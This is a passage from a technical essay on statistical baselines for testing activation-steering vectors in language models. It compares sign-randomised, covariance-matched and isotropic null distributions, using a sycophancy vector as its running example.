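The average effect of the random directions doesn't show how closely each one aligns with the tested vector. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), random directions from shuffled labels have an average effect near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. But reversing all the signs turns a vector into its opposite, so a sign-randomised draw is as likely to point against the tested vector as along it. The effects can therefore average zero even if every draw is strongly aligned one way or the other. Reporting the distribution of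 the draws' cosines with the tested vector, as *SteerCheck* recommends, shows this alignment and doesn't require running the model again.

### A valid p-value can come from a weak test

A p-value is valid if, when the claimed effect is absent, it falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time. For a sign-randomised test, this requires both orders within a pair to be equally likely when the effect is absent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that this symmetry makes the test exact. Validity does not determine how often the test detects an effect that is present.

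In *SteerCheck*, at the same disturbance to unrelated predictions, directions with a cosine near 0.3 to the tested vector have 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.9 have 97%. These averages pool the three families, which also differ in other ways. About 15 of the 320 sign-randomised draws have a cosine of at least 0.9, so at least one of them was likely to match or exceed the tested vector's effect. The vector would still have passed with two such draws, but it failed because there were four. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the vector isn't specific to sycophancy.

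The study also measured the test's sensitivity with a positive control for steering. It planted directions with a known alignment to the behaviour's gradient, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. A planted direction counted as detected if at least three of four versions exceeded the 95th percentile of all three nulls. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 to the gradient were detected, but those with a cosine of 0.15 were not. The tested vector has a cosine of 0.154, so the procedure could easily miss a real effect of that size.

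The validity condition is also doubtful here because, in the pairs used to compute the vector, the positive response always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Flipping a pair therefore also reverses the opening word. As a result, the sign-randomised test can be too weak to detect a sycophancy direction and still mislead by passing a direction for the opening word.

*SteerCheck*'s later experiment, which balanced the plus and minus signs, included a vector that was expected to pass, one that makes models continue English text in French. It passed against all three families in both models tested, so a vector can pass the full procedure. However, none of the passes in that experiment were robust to small departures from the assumption that either order is equally likely.

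### Can a concept inflate its own baseline?

A matched null may also be too strict because the concept itself contributes to the covariance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes the spread of activations within each class from the separation between classes. If a dataset contains equal numbers of examples with and without a concept, its total covariance is

Σ = Σ_W + ¼δδᵀ

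where Σ_W is the covariance within a class and δ is the difference between the class means. Draws from N(0, Σ) therefore contain some of the concept.

Suppose that δ accounts for 20% of the total variance and the rest is spread over thousands of dimensions. A random draw then has a typical cosine of about 0.4 with the concept direction, and the 95th percentile is about 0.70. If a researcher derived the same concept direction from a second dataset and its cosine with the first was 0.6, the result would fall below that percentile and count as chance under the matched null. Under a null drawn from Σ_W, the same value would be overwhelming evidence of similarity.

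The size of this effect depends heavily on the mix of examples in the sample. If a fraction f of the texts contains the concept, the separation between classes adds f(1 − f)‖δ‖² to the variance, which is about 25 times as much at f = 0.5 as at f = 0.01. A covariance matrix from ordinary text, where the concept is rare, would therefore reduce the problem without requiring labels.

The best argument for keeping the full covariance is that labels seldom isolate a concept. If the positive examples also differ from the negative ones in topic or length, some of the variance along δ comes from those differences. Removing that variance from the null would make a topic direction look like a successful concept direction. Using Σ_W is reasonable when the two classes are closely matched in everything but the concept. Otherwise a researcher needs a control that keeps the unwanted difference, such as pairs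 of texts that differ in topic but not in the concept.

### What an isotropic baseline can still answer

Isotropic directions are useful for testing whether the size of a disturbance alone explains an effect, as in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. The models in that study reported an injected position no more often when random directions were injected than when nothing was. An isotropic baseline also needs no sample of activations, so first tokens, outliers and the concept itself can't distort it.

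In *SteerCheck*, the isotropic family is also the only one almost perpendicular to the tested vector. Its average effect is 1.12, about a quarter of the vector's 4.23. This estimates how much of the vector's effect comes from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction, which can't be estimated from the other two families.

But passing this baseline is only weak evidence of which concept a direction represents. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the tested vector had an average effect of 3.07, well above the isotropic 95th percentile of 2.35. Many different directions would pass, including ones for loosely related concepts. To claim that a vector represents sycophancy in particular, a researcher has to compare it with those directions.

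*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both covariance-matched draws and directions refitted to shuffled labels, and finds that only the shuffled-label null, the stricter of the two, separates real effects from artefacts. The null that keeps the fitting procedure was also the strictest in *SteerCheck*, but partly because it resembled the tested vector. To tell whether a null is strict because of such a resemblance, researchers can measure its alignment with the tested direction and check whether known positives pass.
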